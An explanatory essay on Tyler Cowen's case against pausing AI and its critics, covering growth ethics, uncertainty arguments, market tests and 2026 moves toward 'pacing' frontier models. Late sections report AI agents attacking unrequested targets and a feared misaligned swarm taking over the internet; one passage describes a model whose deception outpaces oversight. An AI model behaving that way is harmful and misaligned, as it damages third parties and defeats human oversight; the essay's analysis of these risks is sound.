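# Tyler Cowen and progress studies on the costs of slowing AI

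## Progress studies, economic growth and the 2023 debate over pausing AI

Progress studies is a movement of economists and writers who study the causes of scientific, technological and economic progress and seek to promote it. Its best-known economist, Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, argued in 2023 that there was no turning back on artificial intelligence (AI) and that the United States should go ahead and take the benefits. AI risk advocates argue instead that advanced AI carries a serious risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects (an existential risk), and that policy should respond to it. Some of them want a pause, a deliberate halt to the development of more capable models. Much of the dispute is about the cost of delay, meaning the benefits that people lose or wait longer for when a technology arrives later than it could have.

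The movement got its name from *We Need a New Science of Progress*, a 2019 essay in The Atlantic that Cowen wrote with Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe. They defined progress as "the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries, and they complained that no field studied it as a whole. Psychologists, sociologists and economists each study part of how to find and train gifted students, for instance, but they go to different conferences and publish in different journals. Collison and Cowen wanted a school of thought more than new university departments, and they expected it to give advice, describing progress studies as "closer to medicine than biology." One of their examples was science funding. In 1980 the US National Institutes of Health gave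 12 times as much money to researchers under 40 as to those over 50. By 2019 researchers 50 and older were getting five times as much as those under 40, and hardly anyone had checked whether the change was for the better.

Cowen was worried about stagnation long before the 2023 debate. Jon Baskin, who interviewed him for The Point, recalls that his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* argued that the United States had stalled on a "technological plateau." Cowen has written the economics blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok since 2003. In 2018 he started Emergent Ventures, a philanthropic fund for projects too odd or too small for the big foundations, and he makes the final decision on every grant.

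The movement's main organizer is Jason Crawford, who spent 18 years as a software engineer, engineering manager and startup founder, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile. His blog on the history of technology, The Roots of Progress, grew into a nonprofit. The Roots of Progress Institute trains writers through a fellowship, holds an annual conference, and lists Collison and Cowen as its advisers. It was founded on the ideas that progress does not happen by itself and that people's confidence in technology in the nineteenth century gave way to distrust in the twentieth.

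### Growth and survival in *Stubborn Attachments*

Cowen gave the movement much of its ethics in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He starts from a difficulty that economists call aggregation: nearly every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and there is no agreed way to weigh the one group against the other. His solution, as he explains it in *The Case for the Longer Term*, his own summary of the book, is to look for differences so large that the weighing becomes easy. Denmark today is a much better place to live than Denmark in 1930, for virtually everyone. If much greater wealth is that plainly good, then so are the choices that lead to it, and those are the choices that raise the rate of sustainable economic growth. (By wealth he means something wider than GDP. He would also count leisure and the state of the environment.)

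The case for giving growth such priority rests on compounding. Over 100 years, an income that grows 1 percent a year becomes about 2.7 times as large, while one that grows 2 percent a year becomes about 7.2 times as large. Two countries that both start at $10,000 a head would therefore finish the century at roughly $27,000 and $72,000. After a second century at the same rates, their incomes would be about 7 and 52 times the starting level. Cowen writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point less per year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living.

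These results hold only if the gap between the growth rates lasts. If a country growing at 2 percent a year misses one year of growth and then resumes its old rate, it will be about 2 percent poorer than it would have been, whether 10 or 100 years later. It therefore matters a great deal whether slowing AI would delay growth by a year or two or lower the world's growth rate permanently.

Most of the gains from compounding go to people who are not yet born, so Cowen's argument also depends on their well-being mattering today. Economists routinely discount the future, treating a benefit as worth less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 5 percent, one life today outweighs about 39 billion lives 500 years from now. Cowen called this kind of result deeply counterintuitive in *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler.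 He accepts discounting for a company's cash flows but wants a rate of roughly zero for well-being. In his summary, he allows that the rate need not be exactly zero in every case, as long as the chance of a much better and lasting future has decisive weight in present choices.

Cowen holds that rights limit the pursuit of growth, so nobody may torture and kill innocent people to raise the growth rate, however large the eventual gain. He says little about which rights there are, and in the book he describes them as a placeholder.

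The philosopher Agnes Callard, replying to Cowen in the same issue of Cato Unbound, doubted that anyone can aim at benefits so far off. She wrote that to help people you have to understand how they live, and we have no idea how people will live in a thousand years. Cowen had partly granted this, writing that it is hard to set out to create a concrete benefit even 37 years ahead. He thought the best way to help the distant future is usually to invest in good institutions, norms and rules, which should be useful across many possible futures.

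Both sides of the AI dispute can draw on what the book says about survival. Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, asked Cowen why he put so much weight on growing faster and so little on making sure growth never falls to zero. Cowen answered that the word "sustainable" already covers this, since a civilization that ends has no growth to maximize. He added that growth and stability mostly come together, because richer countries can defend themselves and pay for the science that might one day stop an asteroid. Earlier drafts of the book contained much more on existential risk. Cowen cut that material because other authors had covered it, and said he had never repudiated any of it.

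Cowen also made two concessions. He told Wiblin that if there is a real chance that civilized society will end quite soon, then long horizons cannot guide our choices and "it's not about growth maximization." He also accepts that existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long time scales, according to the Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, a set of notes on a talk he gave about the book. If humanity could last for millions of years, reaching prosperity a century early matters far less than a slightly better chance of reaching it at all. Cowen avoids this conclusion because he expects humanity's future to be shorter. His best guess in 2018 was that humanity would last for centuries but not for 50,000 years, because a terrible war would eventually come. Someone who thinks that humanity could last far longer, or that AI could end it within decades, can accept nearly everything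 else in the book and still put safety ahead of speed.

Yet in the same conversation he gave an early version of his case against a pause. Even if only a society of hobbits could avoid nuclear destruction, he said, we would have no way to create one short of brutal totalitarianism, and the attempt might bring nuclear war closer, so we "can't just slam the brakes on the car." He sounded more cautious about genetic engineering. He expected regulation to largely fail, but he thought most people should be deeply agnostic about where the technology would lead, and in this case he treated that uncertainty as a reason for worry, saying "probably we should be more worried than cheering."

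### Precaution and the call for a pause

Precaution means restricting a technology until its developers show that it is safe enough. The OECD, in *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, finds no universally accepted definition of the principle. Mild versions only rule out a lack of scientific certainty as an excuse for failing to prevent serious damage. Stronger ones require governments to act despite uncertainty, and several formulations require evidence of safety in advance.

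People in progress studies distrust the strong versions mainly because they think societies become safer by trying things. *Towards a philosophy of safety*, by Crawford, argues that people can foresee only so much (nobody guessed at first that X-rays were dangerous) and that general progress protects them even against hazards they have not thought of, as broad-spectrum antiviral drugs would against a new pandemic. A commenter on his draft cited the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that a rule of "trial without error" stops people from doing anything and leaves existing hazards in place. The movement also thinks that caution about medicine and nuclear power has led to avoidable deaths and less clean energy. Crawford does not reject restriction altogether. He counts drug trials as part of pharmaceutical progress, and he accepts bans on research if they are narrow or temporary,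 like the one that biologists observed around the 1975 Asilomar conference while they worked out safety procedures. In his reply to the commenter, he also acknowledged that people cannot learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens, so the worse the risk, the more analysis and planning it needs beforehand.

That hard case became a public controversy in the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, on March 14. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated March 22, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Other AI development would continue, with the labs working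 to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt."

The signatories' main reason was that the labs had entered an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They warned of propaganda, job losses and the loss of control of civilization, and objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology executives. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point the most advanced projects might need to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models, and replied that this point "is now." They cited human cloning and the modification of the human germline as proof that societies can hold back a dangerous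 technology.

The letter is precautionary in the strict sense. Its signatories held that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. That condition has no deadline, and the proposed pause was to last at least six months, so a reader could take the proposal for a short delay or for the start of an open-ended one.

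Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by March 29, including Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was building AI models. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced the support of Bengio, the institute's founder and a pioneer of modern AI. The Future of Life Institute eventually counted more than 31,000 signatures.

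### Cowen's essay

Cowen published his essay *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) on Marginal Revolution on March 27, after the date on the letter but before news reports about it. He does not mention the letter. He argues against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for years that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, and the contributors to LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded. The Free Press, an online magazine, reprinted the essay on May 4 as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). That week, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, left Google and said that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

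Cowen argues that most living Americans have spent their whole lives under two conditions: American dominance abroad, which brought physical safety, and an absence of truly radical technological change. In his view, AI is ending the second, and the first is under strain. Nobody can foresee the results, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels in their early days, so he recommends "radical agnosticism" toward specific predictions, including predictions of doom. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land, and answers that staying on the ground is not an option. The old stability will end whatever anyone decides about AI, so he thinks the useful question is whether "we at least get something for our trouble." He thinks that with AI we do: more intelligence, freely available; help against other existential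 risks; and a longer period of American leadership, whereas waiting might hand the problem to China, since he sees no prospect of international cooperation. The printing press contributed to religious wars and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he argues that anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" and adds that we already have.

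In the same essay, Cowen backs "constructive work on the problem of alignment," the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and mentions that he has paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures. He compares it to improving any other technology, which goes on while the technology is already in use.

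## Can anyone predict what AI will do, and who must prove their case?

Cowen bases his advice to go ahead with AI on the view that nobody is good at predicting the medium-term or long-term results of a radical new technology, although people predict the short term tolerably well. He points out that nobody expected the printing press to help bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, and he makes the same point about fossil fuels and fire. Fire is perhaps his best example, because the obvious warnings about it were true (it burns things down and kills people) and Cowen still thinks humanity was right to use it.

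He concludes that the right attitude to AI is radical agnosticism, "where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely." Extinction is a distant possibility, but so is every other future anyone can describe, so the mere possibility should not carry much weight. He therefore declines to argue with AI risk advocates on their own terms. He thinks people who do argue the details end up frightened because destroying is easier than creating, and destruction is easier to describe than how a transformed society would hold together. He expects anyone who reasons about the future from a blank slate to grow more pessimistic the longer they continue, and to come to believe that the future is predictable.

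### What follows from not knowing

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), he summarized it as the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He gave the example of astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. He argued that people would be about as uncertain as possible, but nobody would conclude that the ship was safe.

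Alexander suspected that Cowen might be counting scenarios. The aliens might want to study us, convert us, buy uranium, settle on Venus or kill everyone. Someone could list a hundred such possibilities and give extinction a 1 percent chance because it is only one of them. But whoever writes the list decides how finely to divide it, and nothing makes the entries equally likely. Even if Cowen is right that every specific scenario is very unlikely, that leaves the size of the total risk open. If AI could end humanity in 30 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1 percent chance, the total risk would be 30 percent.

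Alexander's own rule is that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, and that any other figure needs an argument. This rule has a similar problem, because its answer depends on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide the future into "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not," extinction gets a half, but if we then split the second possibility into "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI disappoints," extinction gets a third. Ignorance alone therefore can't justify a probability, whether high or low. Alexander says he reached his own estimate of 33 percent by thinking about the question a lot, and he wanted to know whether Cowen's "distant possibility" meant 33 percent, 1 percent, or the 5 to 10 percent that the median AI researcher gave in a survey. Cowen's essay gives no figure, and neither does his statement to Baskin, in the interview quoted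 in *I've never been convinced that AI will rise up*, that he has "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world."

Cowen could appeal to the historical record, since the printing press and fire turned out well. Alexander considered this defense and compared two records. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But a more intelligent human species has arisen from an older one about a dozen times, and by his account the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. Alexander objected that Cowen had given no reason for choosing either comparison. He did not claim that the second was the right one.

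The fact that humanity has survived its past inventions is weak evidence of safety. If each of a hundred inventions had carried a 2 percent chance of ending humanity, people would still have had about a 13 percent chance of surviving them all, so a clean record cannot rule out risks of that size. Anyone alive to check the record will also find it clean, because an invention that killed everyone would have left nobody to check.

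Cowen made a similar point in *The Revolution Will Not Be Marginalized*, an episode of Eric Weinstein's podcast The Portal, where he compared the apocalypse to a "naked put." A put option pays its holder when the price of a share or a market index falls. The seller collects a fee and owes the payout. A seller with nothing to cover that payout will do well in nearly every month and eventually go bankrupt. In the meantime, Cowen said, "the optimists always sound like they're right."

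The most detailed reply came from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who agrees with Cowen about almost every other technology. He thinks most technologies that societies have suppressed or slowed were good, with exceptions such as bioweapons. But in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argued that people can often predict an outcome without knowing the path to it. Someone who saw the first fires could reasonably have guessed that humans would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. In a similar Greek story, the gods kept fire from humans because it would let humans displace them, as the gods had displaced the Titans.

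Mowshowitz thinks people can foresee the outcome he worries about most without knowing the steps that lead to it, just as a beginner can foresee losing to a chess grandmaster without foreseeing any of the moves. He argues that if people build something that is more intelligent than they are, works faster and can copy itself, somebody will give it a goal. The most reliable way to achieve most ambitious goals is to take control of the future, and most of the futures that such a system might bring about contain little that humans value.

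The chess prediction is safe, however, because grandmasters have beaten beginners countless times. Nobody has a comparable record for machines that outthink humanity, so the forecast depends on its premises about what such systems would do and how well people could control them. Cowen mocks "nine-part" arguments for AI risk, and a long argument does deserve suspicion if every step has to hold. Five independent conditions that are each 60 percent likely have about an 8 percent chance of all being met. The probability of catastrophe is therefore about 8 percent if catastrophe requires all five, but about 92 percent if survival does. Mowshowitz believes that survival requires many things to go right. Radical agnosticism gives no way to tell which picture is correct, because that requires the kind of argument about how AI works that Cowen would rather not have.

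Cowen is willing to predict an outcome without saying how it will come about when the subject is war. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Economic Growth & the Fight Against Conformity & Mediocrity*, he said humanity has 700 or 800 years at best before some act of mass destruction. He did not know which countries would be involved or whether the weapons would be nuclear, but "it simply will happen is my view."

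Cowen's theory that long argument breeds pessimism is harder to assess. Mowshowitz did not recognize himself in it, and wrote that he almost never hears anyone reason that way. If Cowen is right, we should trust frightened people's confidence somewhat less, but their conclusion could still be true. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference, looked at track records. About a year before the essay, Cowen had said that forecasts of advanced AI arriving soon made his head hurt. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner pointed out that AI then advanced quickly, and that many of the people who had foreseen this, because they were building the systems, were also worried about controlling them. This is evidence against the claim that no one can predict anything about AI. It is weaker evidence against Cowen's position, because he allows for short-term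 forecasts, and knowing what a model will be able to do in two years is far from knowing how it will affect society.

If radical agnosticism is correct, it should make pessimists more optimistic and optimists more pessimistic, as a commenter on Mowshowitz's LessWrong post observed. Cowen would then also have to give up his own forecasts, including his view that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. He answered the question about boarding an unsafe plane by saying that staying on the ground is not an option. That answer doesn't follow from agnosticism, because it is a prediction about what will happen to the world without AI. Mowshowitz replied that he would not board a plane he was only 90 percent sure could land, and that if everyone had to fly eventually, he would get to work on airplane safety.

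So agnosticism by itself supports neither going ahead nor pausing. It favors waiting if people would learn something useful and could still go ahead later, because they can recover from a delay but not from extinction. But it favors going ahead if waiting is impossible or brings its own dangers. In 2018 Cowen treated the same kind of uncertainty about genetic engineering as a reason for more worry, so he evidently does not think it always supports the same conclusion. Aschenbrenner agreed with Cowen that no specific scenario deserves much weight, and concluded that the world needed a huge program of alignment research. He argued that governments want reliable control of their nuclear weapons even though they do not know in advance how an accidental launch would happen.

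According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz had not applied historical analysis or dealt with his argument about China in their replies. This is a little unfair to Mowshowitz, who did discuss China. He granted that a Chinese lead might be worse, but wrote that this does not change how dangerous AI is, and that people who decide to race should at least admit the odds.

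### The demand for formal models

Alexander also attacked the idea that a danger should be treated as zero until it is proven. He recalled that early in the coronavirus outbreak, doctors announced there was "no evidence" of spread between humans when nobody had yet studied the question. The dispute is over the burden of proof, which the 2023 open letter placed on AI developers as a precaution and Cowen places on the people who want to restrict them.

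Cowen gave one reason on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, in May 2023. According to the episode summary he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that the worriers are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. He thinks someone who asks for that kind of power should bring the usual scientific evidence, meaning formal models that go through peer review.

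Cowen said on the podcast that he had asked many well-informed people whether anyone had an "actual mathematical model" of the steps by which AI would destroy the world. He said there are many models for COVID and climate change, and anyone can check their assumptions and test them against data. He had not found one for AI, despite some 20 years of discussion. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes these remarks and links to a prediction market on whether he would concede by October 15, 2023 that such a model existed.

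One commenter there built a simple simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The commenter sent it to Cowen and reported that the two had agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence." Another commenter suggested a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, but doubted that Cowen would like it and thought that requiring every one of a series of conditions to hold did not suit the problem. A third argued that any mathematical model would be a "pretense of knowledge," a phrase of Hayek's, because so much was uncertain about where the technology would lead and what an advanced AI would want.

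That last objection is awkward for Cowen because it is his own argument. Epidemiologists can check a COVID model against past infections. Nobody has data on AI takeovers, and if radical agnosticism is right, nobody could build a model of one that deserved much trust. The lack of a tested model is therefore weak evidence against the risk. Cowen's demand for a model is still partly reasonable, because modelers have to write down their assumptions, and readers can then see which ones drive the result. Economists have since published formal models of the tradeoff between growth and extinction risk, including *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), but these address how much risk is worth accepting, not how extinction would happen.

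### The market test

Cowen's other test doesn't require a theory of how AI works. He argues that if AI risk advocates believe what they say, they should bet on it in financial markets. In August 2026 he discussed an objection from the journalist Tom Chivers. Chivers thought AI would most probably boost the economy enormously, so betting against the market would be a terrible idea. He also saw a serious chance that AI would kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless.

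Cowen answered in *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that Chivers could keep his other investments and also spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are far "out of the money," which cost little because they pay only if prices fall a long way. Cowen expects many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, to include a period of great alarm in which people could cash in their puts well before everyone died. If markets are bad at pricing such risks, as some advocates say, the puts are a bargain. He gives people no credit for owning shares they hope will rise, since these earn a normal return even if their owner is wrong about everything. Few if any of the worriers buy the puts, and he suspects that "deep down" they do not expect AI to be so bad.

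Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, thought Cowen had misread the beliefs of people worried about AI safety. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), he wrote that their investment advice to him has been mostly bullish. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay if the whole market soars. They expect AI to become enormously powerful and think this has a nontrivial chance of ending in extinction. The danger of extinction drives their policy proposals, but an investor cares mainly about how powerful AI becomes, and on that question the opposite of their view is "it's all a bubble." Yglesias found it a little embarrassing for them that their position is so hard to tell apart from AI optimism, and he predicted that his answer would not satisfy Cowen.

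People who bet on a market fall are often betting that AI will disappoint. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, defined by low revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Most AI risk advocates fear nearly the opposite of weak sales.

Economists had argued about a related test before Cowen's post. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reasoned that people who expected to be either very rich or dead would save less, which would push up real interest rates. They took the low rates of the time to mean that markets expected neither outcome soon. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) adds that asset prices should also be low if harmful AI is near, which is consistent with Cowen's argument.

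*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks the reader to imagine a machine that pays $100 one day after AI transforms the world. If money is worthless by then, the last owner gains nothing, so no earlier owner should count on selling the machine, and its price today is zero even if everyone knows the transformation is coming. The writer assumed worthless money for the sake of argument and did not think it realistic. A commenter answered that many investors who expect powerful AI soon do buy AI stocks, because they think property might still matter afterward.

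Buying AI stocks can be a way to insure against AI. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) from his outline, and he warns in the preface that one of its propositions, on blocking AI development, is wrong as stated. In the paper's main example, which is separate from that proposition, a sudden advance in AI makes the economy 50 percent larger but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household has a quarter less to spend. AI companies gain when this happens, so owning their shares would offset part of the household's loss. Someone afraid of losing a livelihood to AI could therefore sensibly buy AI shares, which conflicts with Cowen's claim that only people's bets on a fall reveal what they truly fear. The shares would not help against extinction, and in Chen's model a higher risk of extinction makes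 them less attractive.

A belief in catastrophe may not by itself justify buying Cowen's puts, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose $10,000 buys puts that pay $500,000 if the market crashes within a year. The buyer breaks even on average if the chance of a crash is 2 percent. Now consider someone who expects a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and thinks one catastrophe in five would follow a crash, with time to collect the money. The chance of a payout from that source is only 0.2 percent a year, so the expected payout is $1,000. Even if a crash came before every catastrophe, the expected payout would be $5,000, half of what the puts cost.

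Real estimates lead to similar results. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5 percent over 20 years, or roughly a quarter of 1 percent a year, so at these prices his expected payout would be at most about $1,300. Alexander gave no date for his 33 percent, but spread evenly over 30 years it comes to about 1.3 percent a year and an expected payout below $7,000. Someone who thinks that catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, and that half of all catastrophes would come with warning, should expect $25,000 back on every $10,000 and would find Cowen's challenge much harder to answer.

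The example leaves out how much the money would be worth to the buyer. People buy fire insurance even though they lose money on it on average, because they need money more after a fire. A dollar may be worth several dollars to someone who has just lost their job and savings. If a dollar were worth ten times as much in the crash, the puts would break even at a 0.2 percent chance, the figure in the example. But money is worth little to someone with a few months left to live. A put also pays only if prices fall below a level fixed in advance, so if AI shares boomed earlier in the year, the put could be worthless even after a steep fall.

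Harms short of extinction, such as a huge cyberattack or a war over AI, could also crash the market. If they added 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a crash, the expected payout would rise to $11,000 and the puts would be worth buying. But people who expected those harms would then have the same reason to buy even if they gave extinction no chance, so a purchase would be weak evidence of what the buyer thinks about extinction. The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff* describes investors who bought put options to protect the gains they had already made on AI.

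## Can AI development be stopped or slowed?

If waiting is impossible or dangerous in itself, uncertainty about where AI will lead favors going ahead. Cowen argues that waiting is both. His phrase "no turning back" combines three claims that need different evidence: that nobody can end AI, that nobody can slow it, and that nobody should slow it even if they could.

Few people dispute that AI is here for good, since researchers have published its basic methods and companies in several countries know how to use them. But people may be able to delay a technology they cannot abolish. Nobody can uninvent nuclear power, yet writers in progress studies complain that excessive caution has held back both nuclear power and new medicines. If they are right, societies slow technologies fairly often, and anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain why. The signatories of the 2023 open letter never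 proposed abolishing AI, so its permanence was not an objection to their proposal.

### The "ongoing stasis" argument

Cowen argued in 2023 that Americans could not choose "ongoing stasis," because their dominance abroad and their long technological calm were ending anyway. If they did nothing, he argued, they would go through the upheaval and "quite possibly get nothing in return."

Part of this argument is close to circular. Cowen expected radical technological change mainly because of AI, and mentioned biomedicine only as another possibility. If AI is ending the calm, the calm might last longer without it. His point about American dominance, which he thought might depend on Ukraine and Taiwan, was stronger, because a war there could go badly whatever happens to AI. But expecting one danger is not a reason to accept another. Cowen needs a further premise, either that AI would help with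 the other dangers, which he believes, or that someone else will build it if Americans do not.

Cowen expected China to build advanced AI. Since American companies were ahead, he saw no reason to wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He ruled out an international agreement in two sentences, arguing that governments could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

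Those failures are a poor guide to what two governments could agree on about one technology. The World Trade Organization needs a consensus of more than 160 members, while a useful agreement on AI might start with just the United States and China. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles while they were still enemies. But satellites could count missile silos, and it is harder to see from outside what a data center is being used to train. Cowen could still doubt that rivals would be able to check each other's compliance with limits on AI.

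### Cowen's 2026 columns

Cowen returned to the race with China in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, a column published in The Free Press on March 15, 2026, under the line that governments are tempted to put the brakes on AI but "our enemies won't." According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen argued mainly against nationalizing AI, on the grounds that private companies had built the strongest models, governments had a poor record with advanced software, and a government takeover would hand the lead to competitors. At the time, the Department of Defense and Anthropic were in a dispute over whether to ban Anthropic's Claude models from government work.

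In the closing passage, which he posted on Marginal Revolution as *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen wrote that the biggest risk comes from whichever government has the most powerful AI, because that government could become "the bad guy itself." He included the United States, citing the Vietnam War as an example. He recommended faster technological development, capitalism and careful military procurement, and admitted that these ideas were not entirely consistent.

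This complicates his argument about China. In 2023 he counted longer American leadership as one of AI's benefits. In February 2026 he went further on the podcast episode *AI With a Western Soul*, hosted by Sullivan and Finer, calling the Western character of the smartest AI systems arguably the biggest "soft power win in all of human history." But if Americans might behave worse when others are less able to restrain them, a very large American lead is also dangerous. Cowen still has good reason to want the United States to stay ahead of China, but less reason to want the largest possible lead.

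In August 2026 Cowen wrote another column for The Free Press, answering a friend's question about what could stop AI or slow it significantly. His answer was "Not much." He wrote mostly about a possible financial crash. An AI-oriented hedge fund, Situational Awareness, had lost $35 billion in two weeks in July, and he thought one or more of the major AI companies might go bankrupt. He expected the technology to keep growing regardless, as Amazon, eBay and Google did after the dot-com bubble burst, and as people kept building homes after the housing crash.

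These examples support the claim that a crash would not end AI, but they give weaker support to the claim that it would not slow AI. Americans kept building homes, but they started over 70 percent fewer of them in 2009 than in 2005. Cowen allowed that the exact speed of AI would vary with "economic and political circumstances," although he expected the logic of the technology to matter more. A law or a treaty is a political circumstance, so his answer leaves room for a deliberate delay of a year or two.

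Cowen's forecast that AI can't be stopped or slowed is also hard to reconcile with his warnings about the harm of slowing it. If nothing could slow AI, a campaign for a pause would do little harm, because companies would carry on and the benefits would arrive on time. Warning that a pause would lose us those benefits assumes that it could work, at least in part. Cowen could answer that failed attempts also do harm, since a government might keep the powers it took to stop AI. Or he could argue more narrowly that the United States can slow its own companies but nobody can slow the world, so Americans would give up the benefits and gain no safety. This position is consistent, but it drops the claim that AI is unstoppable everywhere and depends on China continuing to develop it.

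### The June shutdown and the call for pacing

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could take a leading AI model off the market almost at once. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) described the order as an export control directive and reported that the government gave no specific details of its national security concern. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026). Montti's *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (2026) reported that the company also disputed the security concern itself.

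The shutdown lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar 2026) reports that the government never explained its reasons and that the restrictions came after the Pentagon flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

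The episode is good evidence that Washington can interrupt AI and that a large company will comply. It is much weaker evidence that AI development can be slowed, because the order restricted the use of finished models and did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones. The government also did not present the order as a response to existential risk. An order to one American company has no bearing on Cowen's narrower claim about the rest of the world.

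Three months later, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He proposed "pacing," or deliberately slowing the rate at which the most capable models improve without stopping work on them. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet.

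Amodei thought the pause that some people advocated in 2023 would have been premature. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way, so he saw little that researchers could have done with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a lot from models about what goes wrong, and he believed that another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His objection to a 2023 pause differs from Cowen's and leaves open that a slowdown could be both possible and useful later.

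His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

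Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, both backed the call that day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. In a statement reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Their support weakens the idea that the builders of AI will never agree to restraint, but endorsing a slowdown requires little sacrifice from a company until it has to hold back a model that its competitors are ready to match. Anthropic had itself argued that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating any wider deliberation, in a remark quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026).

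In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also rejected the premise that AI's future is inevitable, since regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others.

Amodei's second step needs government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without it. The White House, however, opposed a slowdown. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, listed five groups resisting one. The first was the Trump administration, which he said feared that slower AI would slow economic growth. The others were investors, libertarians and techno-optimists, people worried about China, and progressives who had long insisted that AI did not work. He also cited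 polls in which majorities in both parties worried about existential risk from AI and thought it was moving too fast, and he questioned how long the president could hold out. A later White House accord did, however, urge steps across the industry similar to Amodei's outside evaluators, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

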